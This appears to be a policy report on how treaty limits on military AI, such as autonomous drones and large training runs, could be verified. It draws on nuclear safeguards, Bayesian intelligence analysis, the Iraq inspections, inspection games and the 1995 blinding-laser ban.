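# Verifying limits on military AI: which stages of a programme inspectors should target

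## Verification and the stages of a military AI programme

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreed rule. States have verified limits on missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear tests for decades. No treaty yet provides for verifying limits on military AI, the software that lets weapons and command systems recognise targets, plan or decide with less human input.

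Verifying limits on military AI is difficult partly because inspectors cannot observe AI directly, as they can a missile's length or weight. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon might look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind, because an outsider can see the sensors on an autonomous vehicle but perhaps not the algorithm behind them. AI also has low distinguishability (the ease with which an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones), because the same chips, engineers and models serve both.

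The other difficulty is deciding when to inspect. A weapon programme produces different evidence at each stage: documents when a ministry announces it, purchases when engineers start work, test flights when prototypes exist, and hardware in barracks when it is finished. Writers disagree about which stage inspectors should target. If inspectors look too early, no violation has occurred yet, and if they look too late, the violator already has the weapon it wanted.

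Two invented rules illustrate this. The weapon rule forbids a state from having drones in service that select and attack people without human approval. This is close to the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes such a weapon as one that, once a person switches it on, picks its own target and strikes without further approval. The training rule forbids any undeclared training run above 10^26 operations. Training fits an AI model to data, and its size can be measured by compute, the number of operations (FLOP) the chips perform. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach the limit, while 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months. A run of that size requires a very large building and a great deal of electricity.

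The rules also apply at different times. A state breaks the weapon rule only when the drones enter service, so a year of trials beforehand is lawful. It breaks the training rule during the training run, possibly long before any weapon uses the result, though declaring the run would have made it lawful.

### What a verification regime consists of

A full regime has six parts: a rule, declarations, monitoring, inspection, a judgement on compliance, and a response. The text of the training rule would have to settle what counts, for instance whether later fine-tuning adds to the total, or whether two half-sized runs that feed one model are a single run. Each state would then declare its large data centres and the runs it plans. Monitoring would test those declarations, partly with instruments that the parties agree to install and partly with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites,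 sensors and signals intelligence and need no access to the other side's territory. Inspectors would visit sites on a schedule or in a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site at another party's request. Somebody would then have to decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach, and a breach would need a response, such as a protest, sanctions or a matching build-up.

Many treaties lack some of these parts. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require openness about destroying stockpiles but no formal inspections, and the parties to the SALT and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties relied on their own intelligence collection, as Lamberth and Scharre recount. Verification tools also differ so much in strength that a treaty with verification provisions may involve very little verification. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), which describes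 verification as the operational backbone of an arms control regime, therefore tries to measure its intensity.

Analysts usually judge compliance from indicators rather than proof. Indicators are observable signs that are more likely if a prohibited programme exists than if it does not. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is if the rule is being broken than if it is being kept. If nine in ten states building a forbidden drone would buy thermal cameras in bulk, and three in ten states building only a permitted drone would too, the purchase has a likelihood ratio of three. An analyst who had thought a violation 10 per cent likely should now think it 25 per cent likely, which is enough to justify some questions but not sanctions.

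Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for the United States, supplied the usual standard for how good a regime has to be. In 1988, while the Senate was weighing the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, he argued that verification is effective if the other side cannot go beyond the limits in a militarily significant way without being caught in time for a response that denies it the benefit. The test forgives small cheating. It also makes time part of the definition. Warning time is the interval between detecting a violation and the moment the violation gives a military advantage, and Nitze's test asks whether that interval is longer than the response takes. (Nuclear inspectors put figures on timeliness; nobody has agreed any for AI.)

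This test is harder to meet for software than it was for missiles. One drone that attacks without approval would not change a battle, but twenty thousand might. Building a significant number of missiles takes factories and months, whereas a state that already owns twenty thousand lawful drones could remove the need for approval with a software update. Lamberth and Scharre raise the same problem for inspections generally, since a state could change its software after the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile or enrichment plant.

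### Two nuclear models

Much of the thinking about AI verification borrows from nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared the two because an AI agreement might fail over verification even if states could agree on the rules. But "nuclear verification" covers two quite different activities, and Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, complain that AI writers switch between them freely.

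One approach to verification is the safeguards work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Panda and McKeon call verification within a state. The agency's job is to establish that a civilian nuclear energy programme really is civilian, and above all to detect in good time any diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. A state that refuses safeguards, or that the agency catches violating them, is in noncompliance. Writers on AI usually apply this approach to the chips that train and run AI models.

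The other is arms control between states. The parties agree a protocol, ideally a binding treaty, and then judge for themselves whether what they observe fits the limits. Depending on the treaty, the aim may be general transparency, a cap on numbers, or assurance that nobody is testing. Treaties also vary in how intrusive their verification is. Inspectors under the intermediate-range missile treaty had extensive access, while the monitoring system of the nuclear test ban works entirely at a distance.

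Of the two example rules, the training rule resembles safeguards, because it covers a mostly civilian industry and inspectors must check whether declarations are complete. The weapon rule resembles arms control, because the objects are military and the party asking to see them may one day have to fight against them. Neither comparison is exact. The IAEA can weigh uranium, and a shortfall remains until someone accounts for it, but a chip's past operations leave no material to weigh. An inspector who arrives after a training run has to rely on the chips, the logs and the trained model, all of which the host controls.

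Panda and McKeon also argue that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, with technology a lesser constraint, and they expect the same for AI. They still consider verification worthwhile because governments facing a consequential technology cannot ignore worst cases, and uncertainty about a rival's capabilities makes this worse. On this view, verification is useful even when everyone is complying, since it gives each side a reason not to arm against a threat that does not exist.

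### Four stages

This report divides a military AI programme into four stages, a scheme that no treaty uses. At the stage of stated intent, a government has declared an aim in doctrine, a requirement or a budget request, but has built nothing. In preparation, it gathers people, data, chips and money and runs small experiments, and it can still stop with little loss. In partly committed development, nothing is in service yet, but large training runs, prototypes, trials or production contracts mean that stopping would bring a large loss. At fielding, the system is in service, and a software update can change it.

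Thomas Reinhold, a computer scientist who works on arms control, instead splits the life of a military AI system into seven steps: goal, data, method, training, model, integration and use. The goal step corresponds to stated intent; data and method mostly to preparation; training, model and integration to partly committed development; and use to fielding. This finer division has the advantage of treating the trained model as separate from the weapon that will carry it, so inspectors could examine the model itself by technical means.

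Lamberth and Scharre start from treaties instead. By their definition, arms control can restrict research, development, production, fielding or employment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty acts early, by blocking access to the underlying technology. The mine and cluster munition bans do not restrict the underlying technology, but they forbid developing, producing and stockpiling the weapon. New START let both sides build weapons but capped how many they could have. Other agreements regulate only how armies use a weapon in war. Unlike their list, the ladder omits employment and includes announcement, since a government can announce a weapon before anyone has done research on it.

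The ladder sorts programmes by how hard they are to stop because that matters for Nitze's test. A government that can still stop easily may do so when a rival complains, but one that has signed the contracts will need more pressure, which takes time to apply.

Take an invented state that wants a small drone able to keep hunting infantry after jamming has cut its radio link.

| Stage | What the state does | Cost of stopping |
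|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | The army publishes a requirement for a drone that works under jamming; the ministry asks for a first year's money | An amended document and some embarrassment |
| Preparation | Forty engineers collect thermal footage, rent a few hundred chips and fly modified hobby drones | Low: the staff and chips have other uses |
| Partly committed development | The team trains the final recognition software, flies 200 prototypes against dummies and orders 20,000 airframes | High: cancellation fees, an idle factory, careers |
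| Fielding | Brigades receive the drone with an approval step switched on; a later update lets it attack without one | Very high for giving up the drone, almost nothing for restoring the approval step |

The state complies with the weapon rule until the second half of the last row. Its earlier steps would look the same if it intended to keep a human in charge throughout, because a drone that waits for approval also needs thermal footage, recognition software and trials. The jamming requirement is the best early clue that the drone will strike without approval, since an operator cannot approve a strike when the link is jammed, but a designer could instead have the drone fly home when it loses contact. Even use in combat may not show whether a human approved the strike. A News notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

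Giving up a drone is harder for an army than removing a forbidden feature from one. Armies plan around the weapons they own, and Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states may find it easier to ban a weapon that their forces do not yet rely on. The forbidden feature is trivial to remove and just as easy to restore, so a clean inspection is weak evidence that the drone will still comply a few days later.

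The training rule would not cover this programme, because software that recognises people in thermal images takes far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The rule targets large general-purpose models, which Lamberth and Scharre regard as inherently dual use, with capabilities relevant to cyber, chemical or biological attack by default.

Real programmes also skip stages. An army can buy a commercial drone, add a published model and field the system with barely any preparation for inspectors to observe. Lamberth and Scharre warn that trained models spread quickly once someone releases or leaks them, and that a user can adapt one without repeating the expensive original training. Programmes also return to earlier stages, as when developers use footage from drones in service for the next training run.

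Stated intent differs from the other stages because there is nothing physical to inspect. Analysts who study it often slip from verification into modelling a rival, which means predicting another state's choices based on its interests, beliefs, doctrine and past conduct. A published requirement is evidence for both, but predicting that a state will cheat does not establish that it has cheated.

### Where diplomacy stands

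The main forum for something like the weapon rule is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its group of governmental experts adopted a final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report contains elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons and leaves the legal form open. Campaigners wanted the November review conference to follow the report with treaty negotiations on a one-year deadline, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out.

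About 100 countries had pressed for binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so opposition from a few states was enough to block such rules. When the conference closed on 21 November, it gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

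None of this amounts to verification yet, and the convention has no inspectorate of its own. A News and InfoCom's reports on the outcome describe a dispute over legal force but don't mention declarations, monitoring or inspections, so it is unclear whether the experts' elements include any. Inspectors could not realistically have a text to apply before late 2028.

The United States and China have a separate dialogue on AI. They first held it during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments formally agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They then set the November round for the 27th,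 according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

The agenda for the US-China talks was modest. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

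The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November produced something closer to a rule. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the commitment appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also yet to decide which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough, so the agreement provides perhaps half of the first of the six parts of a regime.

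## Checking what a rival does and predicting what it will choose

The Shenzhen understanding has no agreed monitoring, so each government has to judge for itself whether the other is complying. It can look for evidence of violations, or it can predict the other side's behaviour from its interests and history. Governments do both, often in the same intelligence report. A confident statement about a rival's autonomous drones may be based on photographs of a depot, or on a belief that any army in that position would build them.

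Verification checks whether a rival is following a rule. Under the weapon rule, inspectors would check whether any drone in service today can select and attack people without approval. That is a matter of fact, even if nobody outside the country can find it out. Predicting what the rival will do involves a choice it has not made yet. Its general staff may honestly intend in spring to keep the approval step, then remove it in autumn after losing a battle because the enemy jammed its drones.

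Verifiers and forecasters also rely on different evidence. A verifier uses things that others can re-examine, such as a drone's software, a count of serial numbers or a data centre's power records. A second inspector can repeat the measurement, and the accused state can offer another explanation. A forecaster relies mostly on the rival's incentives and beliefs, judged from what it would gain, what its generals write and how it behaved last time. Two competent analysts can weigh that material differently without either making a mistake.

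Governments also need less proof for some purposes than for others. A ministry can reasonably buy jammers on a one-in-five chance that a rival will cheat, because it accuses nobody by doing so. Accusing a rival of a breach may end a treaty, so it requires much more proof, though how much more is a political choice. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Washington wanted seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and an article in War on the Rocks points out that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

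Inspectors would have to withdraw a finding of breach if their instrument was faulty or the host showed that the suspect drone belonged to a test range and never entered service, and a finding of compliance if a hidden brigade turned up. A prediction is much harder to prove wrong. If an analyst gives a 30 per cent chance of cheating and the rival complies, the analyst may still have been right. Only a long run of similar forecasts would show whether events the analyst calls 30 per cent likely happen 30 per cent of the time, and there have been too few AI treaties to provide one.

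### The same evidence, two verdicts

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, connects the two activities. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. Zlotnick took part in a CIA trial of Bayes' theorem and describes it in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new report, and a computer updated the odds. Someone still had to supply the starting odds, which usually come from a model of the rival when the question is whether that rival is cheating.

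Suppose photographs show an army's brigades receiving new drones with far fewer control stations than the brigades would need to approve every strike. Two neighbouring countries agree that this is four times as likely if the army is breaking the weapon rule as if it is keeping it. Before seeing the photographs, Country A, which has lived peacefully beside the army's country for decades, put the chance of a violation at 5 per cent. Country B, which once fought a war with that country, put it at 30 per cent.

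| | Before | Odds before | Odds after | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5% | 1 to 19 | 4 to 19 | about 17% |
| Country B | 30% | 3 to 7 | 12 to 7 | about 63% |

A and B have the same photographs and agree on how strong that evidence is, but B now thinks a breach is more likely than not, while A thinks the odds are nearly five to one against it.

More evidence would bring both towards certainty, but B would pass 95 per cent after three independent indicators of this strength and A only after five. If the two have to agree before either responds, they lose the warning time between the third indicator and the fifth.

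The indicators have to be independent. Three photographs of one depot are closer to one indicator than to three. Zlotnick gives a subtler example, in which a large power threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then the only believable alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of invasion, which would also involve moving troops, so the movement hardly changes the odds of invasion.

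Some of the other difficulties that Zlotnick lists affect predictions more than verification. Evidence about policy becomes outdated because governments reconsider. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, but an assurance given in June is weaker evidence of policy by September. An authentic log of last March's training run, however, will be as useful next year as it is today for checking whether that run broke the training rule.

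Evidence can also influence a rival's choice rather than reflect it. In 1962, President Kennedy warned Moscow several times against putting strategic missiles in Cuba, hoping to make that less likely. An analyst who weighed evidence mechanically might have counted the warnings as a sign that missiles were coming, since a president is more likely to issue such warnings when they are.

The most troublesome of these difficulties is that an analyst's opinion of the rival affects how far the analyst trusts a report. Analysts who thought Moscow would never be so foolish as to put missiles in Cuba found it hard to believe Cuban refugees who claimed to have seen them. The opinion then counts twice, once in the starting odds and again in the likelihood ratio. If Country A distrusts the photographs enough to halve their likelihood ratio to two, it ends up with a probability below 10 per cent instead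 of 17 per cent.

### Iraq, 2002–03

In the months before the invasion of Iraq, United Nations inspectors were searching the country while the British and American governments were deciding what they believed about Saddam Hussein. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), an official British investigation chaired by Sir John Chilcot, later examined how the inspections and those beliefs had affected each other. In his statement on its findings, Chilcot described an "ingrained belief" in the British policy and intelligence communities that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capabilities, was determined to preserve and improve them and eventually to acquire a nuclear one, and was able to conceal all this from the inspectors.

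That last belief determines how much an analyst can learn from an inspection. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that a programme exists (odds of 9 to 1), and three independent searches find nothing. If each search had an even chance of finding a real programme, each empty result halves the odds, and the analyst's confidence should fall to about 53 per cent. If the analyst thinks concealment is so good that each search had only a 5 per cent chance, the same three results leave the figure at about 89 per cent. These numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the inquiry. If the analyst bases both the 90 per cent and the 5 per cent on the same view of Saddam Hussein, inspectors will find it very hard to correct that view.

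The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and left in March 2003, having found no active programme to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They did find that a missile called the Al Samoud 2 flew further than the 150 kilometres the UN allowed, and Iraq had begun destroying those missiles under their supervision. This was ordinary verification, in which inspectors measured a weapon against a rule and supervised the remedy. It did little to shift the wider belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. According to the Iraq Inquiry, that belief remained influential despite the lack of significant finds, and even after the occupation of the country. On 17 March, three days before the invasion began, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee was still advising Tony Blair that Iraq possessed such weapons, according to The Irish Times' *Chilcot report*.

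If inspectors are more likely to raise an alarm at a guilty site than at an innocent one, a search that finds nothing cannot count against the state they searched, though it can be worthless as evidence. Treating an empty search as a sign that a rival hides violations well is therefore a mistake. Obstruction can count against a state, because a state with something to hide has more reason to block inspectors. In his speech of 18 March 2003, Tony Blair cited seven years of obstruction to dispute the claim that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

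The belief had a basis, since Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors before 1991. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* recounts that two earlier inquiries, one by a parliamentary committee and one by Lord Butler in 2004, found that the government's incorrect claims had at least rested on intelligence. Butler thought some of the government's judgements had gone to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. Chilcot was more critical, finding that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair, before the government published its dossier in September 2002, that it had not established its suspicions "beyond doubt". On this account, suspecting Iraq in 2002 was reasonable, and much of the fault lay in the government's presenting the suspicion as verified.

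### How governments judge intentions

Iraq might be a special case, because its ruler was unusually notorious and a war was already in preparation. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Yarhi-Milo studied three other cases: British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

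Yarhi-Milo compared three accounts of how observers infer a rival's intentions. In the first, they look for actions outside the military sphere that require sacrifices an aggressive state would be unwilling to make, such as pulling out of a foreign intervention or joining a binding organisation. In the second, they watch the rival's armaments, especially for large changes. In the third, her own account, which she calls selective attention, leaders rely on their existing theories and on vivid impressions, above all from meeting the other side's leaders in person. Intelligence services rely on the information they have spent years collecting, which is mostly data on military inventories. The three cases fitted her account better than either of the others.

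This finding describes how people behave, which differs from Bayes' rule in an important way. Under the rule, evidence against a belief should lower confidence in it at least a little, but Yarhi-Milo allows that some leaders do not revise their beliefs at all, even after seeing a costly signal. A hawk can dismiss a concession as a trick, or as something the rival needed to do anyway for economic reasons. Yarhi-Milo did not try to settle whether the leaders she studied had judged correctly, because she would first have had to establish what the Nazi and Soviet leaderships really believed their own intentions to be.

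If the pattern holds for AI, it would cause trouble under both example rules. A state might accept monitoring equipment in its largest data centres, despite real drawbacks, without convincing a hawkish rival leader of its good intentions. A friendlier leader might put too much trust in a personal assurance, such as Trump and Xi's unwritten commitment to human control. Intelligence services tend to infer intentions from inventories, which helps somewhat with the training rule because analysts can count chips and power stations. It helps little with the weapon rule, because a fleet of twenty thousand drones looks the same from above with or without an approval step.

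### An inspection game

Modelling a rival is more useful for deciding how often to inspect it. Game theorists have worked on this since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first studies. The models assume that anyone who cheats does so strategically, expecting inspectors and planning around them (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996, *Inspection games in arms control*).

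The simplest version has one site and one period. The rival decides whether to comply or cheat, and at the same moment the inspector decides whether to visit. Both know all the payoffs. A visit detects a violation with probability *d* and never produces a false accusation. The rival's payoff is 0 if it complies, *b* if it cheats without being caught, and −*f* if it is caught.

If the inspector visits with probability *q*, the chance of catching a cheat is *qd*. The rival's average payoff from cheating is therefore

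(1 − *qd*)*b* − *qdf* = *b* − *qd*(*b* + *f*)

The rival is indifferent between cheating and complying when this equals zero, which gives

*q* = *b* / (*d*(*b* + *f*))

With a gain of 2, a loss of 8 if caught, and inspections that catch half of violations (*d* = 0.5), *q* is 2 / (0.5 × 10), or 40 per cent. If inspectors come more often than that, the rival does better by complying. If the loss from being caught rises to 18, a rate of 20 per cent is enough. But if the loss stays at 8 and *d* falls to 0.2, inspectors have to come every time, and below that no rate of inspection will deter the rival.

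The gain from cheating matters just as much. The War on the Rocks article, which considers a US-Chinese agreement very like the training rule, raises the possibility that a large enough lead in frontier AI would be lasting and decisive. In the game, *b* would then be much larger than *f*. A gain of 80 against a cost of 8 would require an inspection rate of 182 per cent.

To find how often the rival cheats, the model needs the inspector's payoffs as well. Say a visit costs *c*, and catching a violation instead of missing it saves the inspector *s*. If the rival cheats with probability *p*, a visit saves *pds* on average. The inspector is indifferent between visiting and staying at home when

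*p* = *c* / (*ds*)

If a visit costs 1, catching a violation saves 20, and a visit has a one-half chance of detecting a violation, the rival violates 10 per cent of the time. When the inspector also visits 40 per cent of the time, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the rival cheated more often, the inspector would visit every time, and the rival would then want to stop.

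The formula for *p* does not include the penalty *f*, so in this game a harsher penalty lets inspectors visit less often but leaves the rate of cheating unchanged. That result depends heavily on the two sides choosing at the same moment. If the inspector can announce an inspection rate of 41 per cent and the rival believes it, cheating loses on average and the rival complies. A treaty that obliges inspectors to make a minimum number of random visits is one way to make the announcement believable.

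False alarms can discourage inspection, just as the cost of a visit can. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a version in which visits are free but sometimes lead the inspector to accuse an innocent state, which hurts both sides. The inspector then hesitates to verify at all, and the rival exploits this by cheating some of the time. An announcement helps here too. If the inspector always verifies and commits in advance to a sufficiently sensitive procedure, despite the false alarms, the rival's best reply is to comply.

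Avenhaus also applied the approach to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the game has the same structure. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, whereas according to the model, fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks. The model's recommended inspection rate was sensible and roughly matched the rate Munich was using, but the city caught only about half as many fare-dodgers as the model implied. Avenhaus suggests that one reason is that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors and slipped away.

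A rival that can watch inspectors come and go has the further advantage of knowing when no visits remain. Suppose a treaty allows one visit a year, and a visit reveals a violation only if both fall in the same quarter. This assumption fits a training run, which leaves little behind, better than a drone in a depot. After the visit, the rival can cheat undetected in the remaining quarters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves games of this kind for any number of periods and visits. If the penalty for being caught is four times the gain from cheating, and a visit always detects a violation in the same quarter, the inspector's best plan is to give each of the first three quarters a one-in-eight chance of a visit and the last quarter a five-in-eight chance. A rival that waits for the visit and then cheats still succeeds three times in eight. If the inspector can commit to its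 plan, the rival complies only until the visit has been used. A small annual quota, such as the three inspections that Khrushchev offered, is vulnerable to a rival that waits in this way.

In von Stengel's solution, the inspector's best plan is the same whether or not the rival has already cheated successfully, so an inspector who follows it learns about past violations only by visiting. The 10 per cent figure in the simpler game isn't evidence of the rival's behaviour either, since anyone could compute it from the payoffs without observing the rival. Arms control officials have often complained that game theorists assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what it would gain by cheating. This is a fair reply, as long as nobody then presents the assumption as a finding.

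### Acquisition path analysis

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also uses a model of cheating to direct its inspections, but the model contains no estimate of what a state wants. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the method, called acquisition path analysis. Analysts list every technically plausible route by which a particular state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon and divide each route into steps, which inspectors then aim to detect.

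The document's example is a state that has declared a plant for converting uranium and a research reactor. One route would run as follows:

1. Divert some of the declared uranium from the conversion plant.
2. Make it into targets for irradiation at a secret facility.
3. Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium.
4. Separate out the plutonium at another secret facility.

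Inspectors therefore aim to detect the diversion, the secret manufacture, the misuse of the reactor and the secret reprocessing. Any state with those two facilities could take that route, whoever governs it, and the IAEA insists that the analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to. The analysis also shows what a state lacks. If a state has no enrichment plant, the agency can watch for attempts to acquire the technology, as Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, explained in an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*.

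The method is part of a wider change. From the late 1980s, the agency used the same criteria everywhere, setting the frequency and intensity of inspections by the type of facility and the kind and quantity of material. Under its newer "state-level" approach, it considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole and adjusts its inspection effort accordingly. It had tailored plans for 53 states in 2014, and NTI's *IAEA Safeguards System* later counted 132.

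Critics object that tailoring safeguards to each state indirectly allows suspicion to influence them. An inspectorate that treats states differently needs reasons for doing so, and a state's reputation can easily become one of them. Russia, the strongest objector, questioned whether information from third parties, which in practice includes other governments' intelligence, would make safeguards biased and subjective (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). By 2020, the United States and Russia had increasingly disagreed over the changes for about a decade, according to Hibbs (2020), while also arguing over how hard the agency should press Iran.

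The agency answers that only six factors may shape a state's plan, that it assesses them objectively, and that the overwhelming majority of its information comes from states themselves and from its own inspections. Some of the six are easy to check, such as the type of safeguards agreement and the state's nuclear facilities. If a government disputes whether it has a conversion plant, for example, it can invite someone to look. Other factors, such as how well the state cooperates and the agency's experience there, leave more room for opinion.

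In the inspection game, such opinions could change how often a state must be inspected. If inspectors decide that one state values the weapon twice as highly as another, so that *b* is 4 instead of 2, the required inspection rate rises from 40 to 67 per cent. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) uses a game with many players to seek an objective, rational basis for dividing inspections among states. Applying the same formula to every state still requires somebody to estimate the payoffs. The IAEA avoids that particular problem by analysing only what states can do, without considering what they want.

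Third-party information is the harder part of the objection. Baker notes that the IAEA uses voluntary tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites, and such services can be firmly wrong, as they were about Iraq. If a tip only decides where inspectors go, the harm is limited, because an innocent state just has to accept an extra visit, which counts in its favour. The harm is greater if the suspicion behind the tip also influences the verdict. The agency gives a state a clean annual conclusion when it has finished its checks and found nothing that "in its judgement" would be a concern, and critics can reasonably ask what goes into that judgement. A fair inspectorate would have to be able to justify a finding without mentioning why it first became suspicious.

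The method could carry over to the training rule fairly directly. A state planning a secret run would have to obtain chips outside its declared stock or misreport what its declared chips were doing, find power and cooling for them, and then run the job whole or in pieces. Inspectors could set an objective for each step without judging the government's motives. The method suits the weapon rule less well, because an army that already has the drones may need only a single software update to break it.

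Researchers have also begun to have language models play the leaders of rival states in simulated crises. Such a simulation could add to the inspectors' list of ways round a rule, or show how far a forecast depends on one assumption about payoffs. It cannot show how likely a real government is to cheat. If a simulated ministry breaks the training rule in 300 runs out of 1,000, the 30 per cent measures how that language model behaves under those instructions. Showing that it also describes the real ministry would require comparing many such forecasts with what governments later did, and there is no record yet of states keeping or breaking AI treaties. The result is also not evidence of a violation. Its likelihood ratio is one, because the simulation would have given the same result whether or not the real state was cheating.

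## The case for starting with stated intent and research

The first argument for beginning verification with stated aims and research is that a government loses least by stopping then. A rival that objects while the hypothetical drone programme is still forty engineers with rented chips is asking the government to change its plans, rather than to write off 20,000 airframes the army has already ordered.

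Armies also give up a capability more easily when they do not yet rely on it. Lamberth and Scharre list several bans that states agreed in advance, including those on biological weapons, on nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed, and on military bases in Antarctica. Early bans have a mixed record. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, and other early rules failed because negotiators guessed wrongly how a technology would develop. In 1907, negotiators prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities without foreseeing how little air defences would do to stop bombers.

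Knowledge is harder to eliminate than hardware. A government can scrap a drone, but its engineers will still know how they trained it to recognise a soldier lying in long grass. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that the secrets behind better AI are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure. New ideas can also weaken a rule without anyone breaking it. If a laboratory finds a much more efficient way to train models, a run of 10^26 operations produces a more capable model than before, and the training rule permits more than its drafters intended.

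### The ban on blinding lasers

The most useful precedent is a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. As Lamberth and Scharre note, the protocol sets no limit on a laser's power or other technical characteristics. Because the negotiators banned a purpose, they did not have to predict how lasers would develop, and the ban has held so far.

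An inspector cannot determine a laser's purpose by measuring its power. A laser rangefinder might also damage someone's eyes, but the ban on blinding laser weapons does not cover it because its designers built it to measure distance. The distinction depends on what the army asked its engineers to make. The evidence for that is in requirements, specifications and test plans, most of which exist before the weapon does.

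A treaty could copy the wording and forbid drones specifically designed to select and attack people without human approval. Inspectors would then ask to see the original requirement. They would also ask what the engineers wanted the drone to do when it lost its radio link, whether anyone had tested how quickly an operator could approve a strike, and, if the army had never designed an approval screen, why not.

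The precedent has two weaknesses. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, and an army facing heavy jamming may value autonomy much more than it valued blinding weapons. The protocol's success also shows only that states can respect a ban based on a weapon's purpose. The convention has no inspectorate, and nobody has shown that inspectors can verify such a ban.

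### American strategy and budget documents

Most of the evidence at this stage is written, such as doctrine, requirements, budget lines, tender notices and job advertisements. A lack of publications can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but a similar silence would be weaker evidence of a military AI programme, because companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons.

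Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed the current American defence AI strategy, a six-page memo, on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The memo sets up seven projects, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Two of them bear on the weapon rule. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

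Neither description settles whether a person will approve each strike. A government that meant to keep human approval would be about as likely to sign the memo as one that meant to abolish it, so the memo provides almost no evidence about the weapon rule. It is better evidence of preparation. Hegseth gave every part of the department 60 days to submit a plan for hiring AI staff and 30 days to hand over catalogues of its data, and he wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also mentions further initiatives in a classified annex but does not describe them.

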